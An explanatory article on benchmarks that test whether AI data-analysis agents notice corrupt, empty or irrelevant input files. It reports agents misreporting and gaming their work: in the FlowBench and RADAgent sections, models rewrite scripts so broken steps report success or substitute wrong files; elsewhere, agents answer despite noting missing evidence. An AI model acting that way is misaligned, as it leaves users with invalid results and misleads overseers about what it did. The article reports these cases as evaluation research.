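# Testing whether AI data-analysis agents detect and reject invalid or irrelevant input data

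## What it means to test an agent with bad data

A data-analysis agent is a language model that receives data files and a question, runs code or other tools over several steps, and returns a number, a chart, a cleaned file or a written report. General coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can do this work, and people now give them whole analyses with little supervision. An agent that receives a wrong input can still return a result that looks like any other. Researchers test how often this happens by damaging the data on purpose and recording what the agent does.

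*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored test tasks, built from imperfect tables. The paper prints a small table of taxi rides with the question "What is the average fare per mile?" An agent would typically load the file, print a few rows, write a line of code that divides total fares by total distance, run it and report the answer. The three rides cost $18.50, $25.00 and $28.75 and covered 5.3, 8.2 and 7.0 miles, so the answer is $3.52 per mile. Now suppose the third fare reads −1.00, a placeholder left by a faulty system. The same code runs without an error and returns $2.07. An agent that looks at the column first might drop the row and answer $3.22, or it might ask the user what the −1 means.

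*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such agents, describes a run more formally. The run starts with a task *T*, the data in their initial state *D*₀, an environment *E* in which code can run, and a language model *M*. At step *i*, the agent takes an action *a*ᵢ and receives an observation *o*ᵢ, and the data move to a new state *D*ᵢ. After *n* steps, the agent delivers a result *R*. Each observation is only a partial view of the data. If an agent prints the first five rows of a 10,000-row table, it won't see a fault in row 6,000 unless it runs a check that covers that row.

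The harness is the software around the model that gives it its tools, instructions and limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, separates this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which runs the test tasks, records the runs and grades them. "Harness" alone usually means the agent harness. Zhou and colleagues use "workflow harness" more narrowly, for the control structure that governs planning, checking and repair. Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) adopt Anthropic's definitions in *BioAgent Bench*, a suite of ten bioinformatics tasks, and conclude that a score describes a model and its harness together.

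The transcript is the full record of one run, including the agent's messages, code, tool calls and tool outputs. Testers need it because the agent's last message can be wrong about what happened. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends the transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the reservation may not exist in the database. In data analysis, the final number can also be right whether the agent dealt with the bad row or never used it, and only the transcript can show which happened.

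### Planted faults and clean controls

A planted fault is a defect that the tester adds to the input, so the tester knows what it is and where it is. Real files also contain defects, but nobody has a complete list of them, so a tester using such files could not tell whether an agent that reported nothing had missed something. The fault also has to affect the answer. Gu and colleagues construct each fault so that the obvious calculation on the damaged table gives a wrong or undefined answer, and they damage at most 10% of the rows so that the table stays recognisably the same.

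A test with faulty data is paired with a clean control, which is the same task without the fault. An agent that fails on a damaged file might also have failed on the sound one, and only the control can show whether it would have. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) introduces ToxicBench, in which software between the agent and its tools alters what a tool returns but leaves the source data intact. The same agent, with the same model and task, also runs in an unaltered environment, so testers can connect the altered output to the agent's later checks and final answer. *SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) pairs runs more closely in a test where agents order stock at a given price. Both runs in a pair use the same random draw of customer demand, so the difference between their costs measures the fault's effect in currency. Because agents vary from run to run, a single pair is weak evidence, and Anthropic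 advises several trials per task.

Controls also keep a test from rewarding an agent that objects to every file, as a test made up only of broken files would. Anthropic recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, because one-sided tests push developers towards one-sided agents. In its example, a team that only checked whether a model searched the web when it should could end up with a model that searches for almost everything.

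### Kinds of bad input

Bad input is broadly either invalid or irrelevant. Invalid input cannot support the requested analysis as it stands, while irrelevant input may be sound but does not belong in the analysis. Invalid inputs vary widely, and these differences determine how hard a test is.

The crudest fault is a file that no tool can use. In one BioAgent Bench task, the testers made a file of genetic sequences unusable, and the agent exited early. This exit may not reflect good judgement. Fa and colleagues point out that later tools can fail and end such a run, whatever the agent intended.

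Harder cases load normally but contain impossible values. *Data Cleaning*, a 2000 survey by Rahm and Do, gives the example of the birth date 30.13.70, which has a thirteenth month. Software will store it as text without an error. Other values are recognizably impossible only to a reader who knows the subject, such as the resting heart rate of 220 beats per minute that Gu and colleagues imagine in a patient's record. Sometimes each value is fine alone but two of them conflict, as when a taxi ride's recorded end time is earlier than its start time.

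Other values are plausible but wrong. Besanson's example is a 120-day-old price, which is a well-formed number and looks exactly like today's price. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes a red product whose colour field reads "blue". An entry of "XL" would be obviously wrong, but "blue" is a legitimate colour, so a checker needs evidence from outside the field to find the error, perhaps the product description or a second source.

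Missing data may appear as blank cells or as stand-in values, such as the telephone number 9999-999999 in Rahm and Do's list. Stand-ins are more dangerous because ordinary code treats them as real values, as with the −1 fare. A blank cell is not always a defect. Schelter and colleagues note that an empty shoe-size field for a product in the category "notebooks" means only that shoe size does not apply.

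A data set can also have no bad cells and still contain no real relationships between its columns. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, produce such data by shuffling each column independently. Every column keeps its values, and therefore its average and spread, but the values in a row no longer belong together: in a table of people, the age in row 12 would now come from one person and the income from another. Any relationship an agent reports between the columns is then an accident of the shuffle. Few users would upload shuffled data, but they are useful as a test because the correct answer to "does X affect Y?" is known in advance, which is rare in data analysis.

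The remaining case is irrelevant input, which is called a decoy when the tester plants it. For a BioAgent Bench task that compares genomes, the testers added the genome of an organism that did not belong in the comparison. The agent collected every file whose name ended in ".genomic.fna" and so included the decoy in its analysis. The decoy contained no errors, so the agent could have recognized it only by comparing the file with the task.

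Most of these categories are much older than language-model agents. Rahm and Do classified data problems in two ways. First, they separated faults within a single source from faults that arise when sources are combined, such as when one table holds dollars and another euros. Second, they separated schema-level faults, which a stricter definition of the table could have prevented, from instance-level faults, which it could not. For example, a rule about column types can't prevent a clerk from typing "Liipzig" instead of "Leipzig". Besanson maps the eight fault types in *SARC-DQ* onto this scheme.

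Engineers later automated part of the checking. Schelter and colleagues, at Amazon, built a system in which users write "unit tests" for data, like the small tests programmers write for code. A user at a video service might require that no customer number is missing and that every viewing starts before it ends. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes a related system at Google that checks several petabytes of data a day for anomalies, for hundreds of product teams. One difficulty it lists is that machine-learning pipelines can "soldier on in the face of unexpected patterns", and agents have the same problem. At Amazon, someone who knew the data could write the checks in advance, whereas an agent often sees a file for the first time, without such checks, and has to work out for itself what would count as odd.

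### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the problem

Most benchmarks for data agents supply the right files in good condition. Chen and Arifuzzaman describe several well-known examples in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*. DS-1000 consists of curated programming problems with explicit specifications and reference inputs. DA-Code and DataSciBench let the agent work over several steps, but still specify which files to read and what they contain. Such benchmarks can test whether an agent computes the right answer from a given table, but not whether it would notice a problem with the table, because the tables have none. One exception is KramaBench, which Chen and Arifuzzaman regard as the closest to their own work and which deliberately uses large and unclean collections of files.

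The way these benchmarks grade answers has a similar effect. *DSAEval* (2026) compares nine earlier benchmarks, and all nine use closed formats: unit tests on the code, matching against a stored answer, comparison of a performance figure, or multiple choice. None of these formats gives credit for pointing out that the input looks wrong. *DSAEval* itself uses a more open format, in which judge models score the agent's reasoning (30%), code (30%) and final result (40%) on 641 problems drawn from 285 data sets. But it first excluded almost three quarters of the candidate problems, including some that had no clear answer and some that depended on unavailable data. This is sensible for a test of skill, but it also removes many of the situations in which an agent ought to object.

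Some researchers had already tested robustness, mostly by shuffling a table's rows or columns. This moves whole rows or columns and leaves each record intact, unlike the shuffle that Rewolinski and colleagues use. Gu and colleagues observe that the shuffled table is still well-formed, so an agent that ignores data quality can pass. On the RADAR benchmark, o4-mini with code execution, then a recent OpenAI model, answered 100% of the questions correctly on clean tables, but its performance fell by 59% on the damaged versions, a problem that testing on clean tables alone would have missed.

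### Silent failure

Chen and Arifuzzaman describe a task that shows why the quiet errors deserve most of the attention. A model had to compute monthly returns for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from a file of the index's members. Each row held a date and one long comma-separated string of tickers (the short codes under which shares trade), but the model expected the more common layout with one column per ticker. It used up its attempts rewriting the code that reads the file and produced no output.

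That version of the mistake was harmless because someone would investigate it the same day. If the code had made the same assumption but read only the first ticker in each row, the agent would have delivered a normal-looking table of monthly returns for one stock, labeled as the whole index. The table would then go into a model or a report, and the error might surface weeks later as a puzzling result that people blame on something else.

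A silent failure is a wrong result that arrives with no error message or warning. Definitions vary slightly, as Zhou and colleagues also include runs that time out without a meaningful output, while Chen and Arifuzzaman emphasize the missing caveat. The $2.07 taxi fare fits all of these definitions. The S&P 500 file had no defect, but its layout was unusual and the model made a wrong assumption about it. An agent can therefore fail silently on sound data, and a tester who plants only damaged values will miss such failures.

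### Four outcomes, and what the agent does next

With planted faults and clean controls, every run falls into one of four cells.

| | The agent warns | The agent does not warn |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault in the input** | Detection | Miss, and a silent failure if the result is also wrong |
| **Clean control** | False alarm | Correct silence |

The detection rate is the share of runs with a planted fault in which the agent says something is wrong. It means little without the lower row, since an agent that warned about every file would reach 100% while wasting its users' time and losing their trust. The tester must also decide what counts as a warning, because a user who reads only the final report will miss a doubt that appears only in the middle of the transcript.

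An agent can also flag corrupted input and still carry on. This happened in three BioAgent Bench tasks, where the agent typically tried another analysis or downloaded reference data to get around the damage. These runs would be successes if the test measured only detection, but failures if it required the agent not to proceed with invalid data.

The reverse happens too. An agent could drop the −1 fare, answer $3.22 and never mention it. The arithmetic is defensible, but the user does not learn that a third of the rides were left out. Older validation systems made someone choose the response beforehand. In an example from Schelter and colleagues, a new batch of records triggers a warning if its size is more than three standard deviations from the past average, and an error if it is more than four. People who give an agent a file rarely specify such rules.

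Testers therefore have to choose which behaviour earns a pass. They have chosen differently, and some score several of these at once:

- The agent recognises that a file is corrupt and stops.
- The agent leaves out files that do not belong in the analysis.
- The agent repairs or removes the bad values and still reaches the right answer.
- The agent finds no effect in data that contain none.
- The agent reports the fault although nobody told it to look for one.
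- The bad evidence stays out of the final answer, whatever the agent noticed on the way.

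## First view: the agent should notice a corrupted file and stop

Suppose a hospital gives an agent a patient's sequencing data and asks it to look for a disease-causing mutation, but the file is damaged. If the agent runs the analysis anyway, the software may find no mutation because it could read almost none of the data. The agent would then deliver an empty list, just as it would for a patient without the mutation, and the doctor couldn't tell the two cases apart. No further analysis can recover the lost data. On this view, the agent should recognise that the file is unusable, deliver no result and explain why.

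Fa and colleagues argue for this standard in sensitive work such as clinical diagnostics. They write that in such work, whether an agent produces a result matters less than whether it can "reliably detect when it should not proceed" and justify its choices from the data. In their conference slides, they extend the requirement to regulated settings in general.

Few benchmarks test whether an agent notices a corrupted file and stops. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents hold back, notes that capability tests measure completion and that tool-use tests rarely reward stopping. Research on when models should decline has mostly used single text questions, and tests of whether agents refuse have often used malicious requests. With a corrupted file, by contrast, the request is legitimate, and the reason to stop appears only once the agent has opened the data.

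### Ten pipelines on clean data

Each of the ten tasks in BioAgent Bench is a pipeline, a chain of programs that turns raw biological data into a table of results. The tasks include finding the mutation behind cystic fibrosis in a large family, identifying the virus in a sick dolphin's faeces, and comparing gene activity in human muscle before and after exercise. The agent receives a prompt, the input files and, where needed, reference data such as a standard genome, and must deliver a table with specified columns. To limit the computing required, Fa and colleagues included only tasks that run in under four hours with 48 GB of memory, which favours small organisms.

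Fa and colleagues tested ten leading models on these tasks, using three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and OpenCode, which works with models from many developers. The agents had internet access. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the runs. It was given the expected table, the agent's table and a list of the folders and files the agent had created, but not the agent's messages. From these it estimated the completion rate, which is the share of required steps the agent had finished. The testers used a model as the grader because a task can have several valid chains of tools, and because no expert could have checked all the intermediate files by hand.

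On clean data in the Codex CLI harness, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the steps, Gemini 3 Pro completed 96.6%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 92.5%. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was GLM-4.7, at 82.5%. Some models scored very differently in another harness, OpenCode. Gemini 3 Pro fell to 68.0%, while MiniMax M2.1, an open-weight model, rose from 12.5% to 73.6%. Opus 4.5 still completed 93.3%.

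A 100% completion rate does not mean that every answer was right, because the grading prompt instructed GPT-5.1 to prioritize completing the pipeline over getting correct results. Fa and colleagues conclude that completion is necessary but insufficient, which is partly why they tested the agent on damaged files.

### What the testers did to the files

In six of the ten tasks, the damage was the same. A sequencing machine produces "reads", short strings of the letters A, C, G and T, and attaches a quality score to every letter. The score *Q* expresses the estimated probability *p* that the letter is wrong:

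*Q* = −10 log₁₀ *p*

A score of 30 means a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, and a score of 0 means an error probability of 1. Fa and colleagues replaced about 90% of the letters with N, the code for "unknown", and set every score to 0. A read of 150 letters would keep about 15 known letters, all marked as unreliable. In the task on evolving *E. coli* bacteria, they damaged only the ancestor's files and left those of the two evolved lines intact.

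The testers corrupted the data for each of the other four tasks in a different way. The muscle task uses a count matrix, a table of how much of each gene's RNA was found in each cell. The testers changed every entry to 777. The file still loads, but it can no longer be used to tell an active gene from a quiet one.

For the cystic fibrosis task, the researchers scrambled the metadata, the information describing the samples. The family has 17 members, and the search depends on knowing who is ill and who is related to whom, because a recessive disease appears only in people who inherit a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. The scrambled metadata no longer matched the prompt, which named the three affected siblings.

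The Alzheimer's task compares three strains of mice that serve as models of the disease. For one strain, the testers substituted a results table containing constant values, so no gene stood out. In the last task, which compares the genomes of four bacteria, they inserted 1,600 extra copies of the letter A at random places. The file still looks like a genome, but cells read genes three letters at a time, so one extra letter in the middle of a gene garbles the rest of that gene.

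### Seven detections and one clear stop

Fa and colleagues read the transcripts by hand to decide whether the agent had detected the damage. They looked at the messages and tool calls that mentioned the corrupted files, and noted whether the agent explicitly flagged a problem and whether it then tried to continue. A remark in the middle of a run could therefore count as a detection. This rule is generous, because the deliverable was a table with fixed columns and no place for a warning.

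| Task | Damage | Flagged? | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle cells before and after exercise | Every count set to 777 | Yes | Stopped |
| Gene activity in a yeast | Reads about 90% N | Yes | Exited early, with unusable sequences |
| Counting RNA transcripts | Reads about 90% N | Yes | Carried on until a tool failed |
| Evolved *E. coli* | Ancestor's reads about 90% N | Yes | Downloaded reference data and carried on |
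| Variants in a human reference sample | Reads about 90% N | Yes | Carried on |
| Microbes in two water samples | Reads about 90% N | Yes | Carried on |
| Virus in a dolphin | Reads about 90% N | Yes | Not described |
| Cystic fibrosis in a family | Scrambled metadata | No | Carried on and gave wrong results |
| Alzheimer's mouse strains | Constant values in one table | No | Carried on |
| Four bacterial genomes | 1,600 inserted letters A | No | Carried on |

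The agent flagged the fault in seven of the ten tasks (70%), but it both flagged the fault and stopped in only one to three (10–30%). Fa and colleagues describe only the muscle run as the desired behaviour. Counting the yeast run makes two, and counting the dolphin run, if it also ended well, makes three. For the hospital in the opening example, the relevant rate is how often the agent stopped.

The *E. coli* run shows what can go wrong when an agent works around a fault. The task was to find which mutations the evolved lines had acquired relative to their ancestor. The ancestor's reads were destroyed, so the agent downloaded reference data and continued. But a published *E. coli* genome is not this experiment's ancestor. If it is used in the ancestor's place, any difference that already existed between the two will look like a mutation that arose during the experiment, and the finished table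 won't show the error.

The seven detections also cover only two of the five kinds of damage. Six involve reads full of Ns, and the seventh involves the matrix of 777s. The agent missed all three other kinds, in which the files load normally and have roughly the right shape. Fa and colleagues think a human practitioner would usually see at once that such files are untrustworthy. That seems right for a table of constant values, but it is less obvious for 1,600 letters scattered through genomes that are millions of letters long.

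All of these results probably come from GPT-5.2 running in Codex CLI. Fa and colleagues refer only to "the agent" when they describe the damaged-file runs, but they used that model and tool for the neighbouring analysis, which repeats each task on clean data, and they report both sets of results in one table. Claude Opus 4.5's perfect completion rate therefore doesn't indicate how it would have treated the damaged files.

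### Was carrying on the agent's own choice?

Each task was run once per condition, and the agent was far from consistent even on sound data. Fa and colleagues repeated the clean tasks, usually four times each, and compared the results using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The average was 0.43, with transcript counting at 1.000 and the *E. coli* task at 0.000. An agent that varies this much on clean files might well have stopped in a second run where it carried on in the first, or the reverse. Ten single runs also leave a wide margin of error around "7 of 10".

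Most of the damage also interfered with the software. Programs that place reads on a genome generally start by looking for short exact matches, and there are hardly any when nine in ten letters are missing. That the yeast and transcript runs ended early is therefore weak evidence about the agent's judgement. The matrix of 777s is better evidence because nothing forced the agent to stop, but it is only one run.

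The system prompt, the instructions that the agent received with every task, also encouraged it to continue: "If inputs are missing/ambiguous, try to derive them using other tools." It told the agent to stop once the final result was in the results folder, but not what to do if the data could not support a result. An agent that found unreadable reads and looked for a replacement was arguably following its instructions. A fairer test of this view would tell the agent that it may decline, or at least not tell it to work around problems with the inputs.

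The grader's preference for completion can't have influenced the agent, which never saw the grading prompt. But the benchmark's main score penalises the behaviour that the damaged-file test is meant to detect. An agent that stopped at a corrupt file would leave the later folders empty, and GPT-5.1 would count those steps as missing. Fa and colleagues kept the test separate from the main score by judging the damaged-file runs by hand. The conflict would matter more if developers used the completion score to train models, one of the uses Fa and colleagues had in mind when they designed the suite, because those models would learn to finish. For future versions, they plan to build robustness into the main score.

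Their own list of limits includes some of these points. They call the results on altered inputs suggestive because they come from single runs. They consider their range of faults narrow compared with practice, where an analyst may face several plausible files, misleading names, truncated files or slight format violations. They add that the cases most relevant to safety are valid files whose contents make no biological sense. They also warn that a language model used as a grader can reward work that only looks plausible and can count the steps of a pipeline differently between runs.

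### Broken steps in FlowBench

A second benchmark, *FlowBench* (2026), treats refusal as the correct answer from the start and covers many more models. It runs 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the same harness, and scores planning, recovery from faults and interpretation of results separately, on the grounds that a model can be good at one and bad at another. In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, Kurjan and Cribbs describe the recovery test. They deliberately break a pipeline and record how the model proposes to respond, three times for each model. The faults include a file of reads that breaks off partway, an empty input file, and a command set up for single reads that receives paired reads.

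An agent may repair some of these faults, such as a wrong setting in a command. But nobody can repair a file of zero bytes, and for faults of that kind Kurjan and Cribbs accept only stopping and raising the alarm as safe. They worry most about an "unsafe repair", in which a model changes a script so that a step returns "success" while the data remain invalid. Later steps usually rely on the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends to signal success or failure. The pipeline therefore runs to the end, and the error message that might have alerted someone is gone.

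Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 75% correct refusals and no unsafe repairs. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made unsafe repairs in 50% of cases, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42%. These differences are too large for the single agent in BioAgent Bench to represent agents in general. According to *FlowBench*, models built to reason at length before answering were among the least reliable at recognising a fault that nobody could fix. One possible explanation is that a model trained to persist until a problem is solved treats a broken file as another problem to solve, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

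The same models behaved differently when they were asked about finished results instead of being given a pipeline to fix. Every model declined to answer questions that the evidence could not answer. Kurjan and Cribbs conclude that declining a question and halting a pipeline are separate skills, and that models have learned only the first. They recommend that agents refuse rather than repair. They also want separate software to check whether files are intact and have the expected structure, so that the decision isn't left to the model alone and it can't mark its own broken work as done.

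Guo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *RADAgent*. Their agent uses an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters to run a 16-step pipeline that extracts genetic markers from crayfish DNA. After each step, a separate program normally inspects the files on disk and ignores the model's own reports of success. The researchers disabled that program and injected five faults. One was a corrupt VCF, the standard file type for listing genetic variants. The model substituted a wrong file, and the run ended with the status "SUCCESS" and an invalid output. In another case, an input was missing and there was no backup. The system retried the step five times and never called the repair agent designed for such cases.

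The separate check also has gaps. It reliably catches files that are missing, empty or header-only, but it caught only 39 of 87 faults in a broader artificial set and let through some files that broke off in the middle of a line. By comparing outputs with stored correct versions, Guo and colleagues caught all 12 files that were well-formed but numerically wrong. This requires a correct output produced beforehand, so it works for testing a pipeline but not for checking the results of a patient whose data nobody has analysed yet.

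### Newer models, with the evidence removed

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested successors to the models in BioAgent Bench, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. Zhang and Li took 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, the same type of data as in the muscle task, and edited the files to remove the evidence for the correct answer. Depending on the question, they deleted the gene it asked about, removed a group of cells needed for a comparison, or made the candidate groups equal. The files still loaded, which avoided the problem of damage that breaks the software, and a statistic chosen in advance confirmed that the files no longer supported any answer. As a control, Zhang and Li also shuffled the order of cells and genes without changing the evidence. The Claude agents' answers then matched their original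 answers 98% of the time, the same rate as when they ran the original task twice.

After the testers removed the evidence, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question. In 84% of those runs, they gave the original answer anyway. An agent both raised the problem and withheld that answer in about 6% of all runs. In one run, the question was which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels, and the testers had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing but chose it as "the only option left". The answer received full marks under the benchmark's official scoring. Across all such runs, the Claude agents still received 77% of the available credit.

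The gap between noticing and stopping is therefore at least as wide here as in BioAgent Bench, even though these agents had more opportunity to object because they were asked in every run to state whether the data supported their answer. The newer models were not clearly better at flagging the missing evidence. Opus 5.5 did so in 41% of runs, but Sonnet 5 did so in 31%, no more often than the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

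The comparison with a corrupted file is imperfect. These agents could often answer from memory, and the Claude models got 83% of the questions right with no data. The agents could also reach the right option by ruling out the others, and the format required them to pick an option.

Zhang and Li gave agents the option of answering "the provided data are insufficient". When the evidence was missing, agents in Claude Code earned less than half as much credit for the original answer with this option as they did without it, and their accuracy on intact data did not change. This suggests that much of the failure to stop comes from tasks that accept only a finished answer. BioAgent Bench also used such tasks. Its agents were asked for a completed table, and the system prompt included no alternative.

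## The agent should leave irrelevant material out

Checks for damaged data do not help an agent exclude a file that is valid but irrelevant. Suppose a folder holds a hospital's admissions for 2024 and 2025 in separate files with the same layout, and a user asks for the average length of stay in 2025. Both files load and pass any check for missing cells or impossible values, so the agent must rely on the question to choose the right one. If it combines them, it will report a believable average for the wrong period.

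An agent should stop if its only data are destroyed. Here the 2025 data are sound and can answer the question, so the agent should use the 2025 file, leave out the other and carry on. A tester can expect a finished answer whether or not the agent leaves the other file out, so the tester has to check which data went into the result.

### Ten planted files

BioAgent Bench includes a decoy test for each of its ten pipelines. Fa and colleagues added irrelevant material to the task and checked whether the agent used it. They searched the transcript for references to the decoy in code and commands, then checked whether a command had taken it as input, a script had loaded it or a later step had merged it into the results. A mention alone is weak evidence of failure, because an agent may need to look at a file to decide that it doesn't belong. Searching for the decoy's filename can also miss cases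 where a command selected files only by the ending of their names, so the tester has to check which files each command matched.

| Task | Planted material | Used? |
|---|---|---|
| Four *Micrococcus* genomes | Genome of *E. coli* | Yes |
| Microbes in two water samples | Database of viruses | Yes |
| Gene activity in a yeast | Genome of a related yeast | No |
| Variants in human sample NA12878 | Reads labelled NA12877 | No |
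| Virus in a dolphin | Genome of a beluga whale | No |
| Cystic fibrosis in a family | Random list of genetic variants | No |
| Alzheimer's mouse strains | Results table with random genes and statistics | No |
| Evolved *E. coli* | Control reads consisting only of N | No |
| Muscle cells before and after exercise | Cell-marker table with obviously wrong values | No |
| Counting RNA transcripts | Short file of random transcripts | No |

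The agent used the decoy in two of the ten tasks. One was the genome comparison described earlier, in which it took every file with a certain ending. The prompt mentioned four *Micrococcus* genomes, so counting the files would have revealed the fifth, *E. coli*. The task asked for gene clusters present in all the genomes, so a cluster shared by all four *Micrococcus* genomes would be left out if *E. coli* lacked it. The user would then receive a shorter table with the right columns and no error message.

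The water-sample task asked which bacteria were present and in what proportions. Programs for this job compare the reads with a database of known organisms and can report only the organisms in it. The agent used the viral database, but the task needed a bacterial one. Fa and colleagues attribute both failures to the agent's reliance on surface cues, a filename in one case and a readily available default in the other.

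The first five decoys in the table are well-formed biological data or reference files that belong to some other analysis, and the agent used two of them. The other five contain random, empty or plainly wrong values, and the agent used none of them. An agent could have avoided those five by checking only whether each file looked trustworthy, without considering whether it was relevant to the analysis. The 20% failure rate may therefore understate how often agents use decoys that are well-formed but irrelevant.

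Ten single runs are too few to settle this, since two failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Some of the labels are also debatable. Analysts who look for viruses in an animal's faeces often remove the animal's own DNA first, and belugas are related to dolphins, so an agent without a dolphin genome could reasonably have used the beluga genome for this.

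### Irrelevant text is a different problem

BioAgent Bench also has a condition in which the irrelevant material is text. Fa and colleagues left the data files unchanged and put 808 to 1,877 words of background in front of each prompt. The text was on topic but added nothing the agent needed. For the water samples, it explained what metagenomics is, what a taxon is and how nutrients can change a microbial community.

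The agent completed 28% fewer steps on average, but the change varied widely by task. Completion fell by 100 percentage points in three tasks (yeast, water samples and muscle cells), fell by 12.5 to 20 points in three others, did not change in three, and rose by 75 points in the *E. coli* evolution task. In the runs where completion collapsed, the agent repeatedly restated the task in slightly different words, then ended without producing substantial intermediate files.

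The length of the added text alone doesn't explain the pattern. The three tasks whose scores collapsed had among the shortest additions, between 832 and 958 words, while the genome comparison had the longest and lost only 20 points. The *E. coli* task gained 75 points, so the agent had finished at most a quarter of it in the run without the extra text. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs.

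A decoy file and a padded prompt cause different failures. An agent misled by a decoy file still returns a result, but the decoy contaminates it. The padded prompt mostly prevented the agent from reaching a result at all, which a user would notice immediately. Counting both as "distraction" would hide which failure a given agent is prone to.

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that irrelevant text can also lead to a wrong answer. Its Data Agent Benchmark gives agents a file of hints about faults in each data set, and a hint may matter for some questions and not for others. In one case, an agent had already reached the right answer when it read a hint about damaged identifiers that did not apply to its question. It concluded that it must have missed something and reported a wrong answer instead. Without the hints, it answered correctly in two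 of five attempts. The overall effect was small. Removing the hints changed the three tested agents' accuracy by between −4 and +2 percentage points.

### Choosing among many files

A planted decoy is one wrong file among a few right ones. In practice an agent may face hundreds of files, most of them irrelevant to any given question, and has to find the few it needs. A tester can score this choice with two measures:

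precision = needed files used ÷ all files used

recall = needed files used ÷ all needed files

Precision falls when the agent uses something irrelevant, and recall falls when it leaves out something it needed. The usual combined score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

Testers also have to decide which files are relevant. A tester who plants a decoy knows that it is irrelevant. In a large collection, testers usually label the files used by a reference solution as relevant and all others as irrelevant. These labels can be too strict, because an agent loses credit if it uses a different file that contains the same figures.

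KramaBench is built on such collections, called data lakes, which hold many raw files in irregular layouts. It has 104 tasks in six fields, including astronomy, wildfire and archaeology. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) adapts these tasks to test the search for data separately from the analysis, with the agent aiming to find the benchmark's reference sources. The astronomy collection alone contains about 1,500 tables after conversion. The paper also adds an artificial data lake of tables with similar structure but varying quality, so that an agent can't choose between them by structure alone.

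*Fail Loudly* (2026), which presents an auditable runtime for agents' analyses, also isolates the problem by running KramaBench in two settings. The agent must find its sources in the whole collection in the first setting, and receives only the correct sources in the second. The difference between the two scores measures how much having to choose sources lowers the agent's performance.

Irrelevant files appear to lower accuracy only modestly. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from KramaBench's developers that supplying only the correct files raised accuracy by 0–7%. At that time, the best published agent scored 56% and human experts 77%. In the paper's own, more recent tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82%, GPT-6 Astra 81% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 79%, all above the human score. These figures measure correct answers, so an agent that scores this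 high must usually have found the right data.

An agent that finds the right file must still choose which data to use from it. Across the five benchmarks that Sourati and colleagues used, selecting the wrong part of the data was the most common cause of wrong answers among agents that had inspected the data. The paper gives the example of a sales table with one column of prices and another of discounted prices. Both columns are valid, so the agent has to use the question to decide which one belongs in the calculation.

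The study also tested whether a written guide describing each data source helps. The prompt included the guide entries most relevant to the question. The guide contained no answers, and the agent was supposed to verify every entry. Weaker agents that tended to give up early gained 4.6 percentage points. The strongest agents gained nothing on average, and some stopped inspecting the data because the guide had already described it. In the runs where this happened, their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. The guide was rarely wrong, but agents still needed to open the files it identified as relevant.

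The Data Agent Benchmark tests combining files more than finding them. Each of its 104 questions requires data from at least two databases. GPT-5.5 in Codex answered 57% correctly on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code 48%. The number of tables predicted difficulty poorly. All three agents scored between 80% and 84% on a stock-market data set with 2,754 tables, but none answered any question correctly about a patents data set with two tables. The patent dates were written in many different ways, and the agents' code couldn't read all of them.

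Ma and colleagues attribute 11% of wrong answers to incorrect data selection, 57% to faulty implementation and 31% to a faulty plan. Their categories differ from those of Sourati and colleagues, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Ma and colleagues count an error as data selection when the plan is right but the agent queries the wrong source, such as by looking for a book's language in the description column when another column holds it. An agent that uses the right table but filters it wrongly would probably fall under planning or implementation. The percentages are approximate, because a language model assigned the categories and a human reviewer fully agreed with it in 20 of 30 cases.

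### Leaving out too much

An agent can avoid every decoy by using very little data. Suppose a shop has twelve monthly sales files for 2025, and a tester adds three decoy files from another shop. Each file records sales of £10,000. The user asks for the first shop's sales in 2025, so the right answer is £120,000. One agent uses all twelve of the shop's files and one decoy. A second uses only six of the shop's files, the ones whose names follow the pattern it expects.

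| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Files used | 12 needed, 1 decoy | 6 needed, 0 decoys |
| Precision | 92% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 50% |
| F1 | 96% | 67% |
| Reported sales | £130,000 | £60,000 |
| Did it avoid the decoys? | No | Yes |

A test that checks only whether an agent used decoys fails the first agent, whose answer is 8% too high. It passes the second agent, whose answer is half the correct value, and would also pass an agent that opened no files.

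F1 ranks the two agents correctly here, but it counts files and doesn't measure how much damage each one does. One decoy out of thirteen files changed the sales total by 8%. One extra genome in the *Micrococcus* comparison could remove a large part of the list, because a cluster is listed only if it appears in every genome. A tester therefore needs to check the final answer as well as the files.

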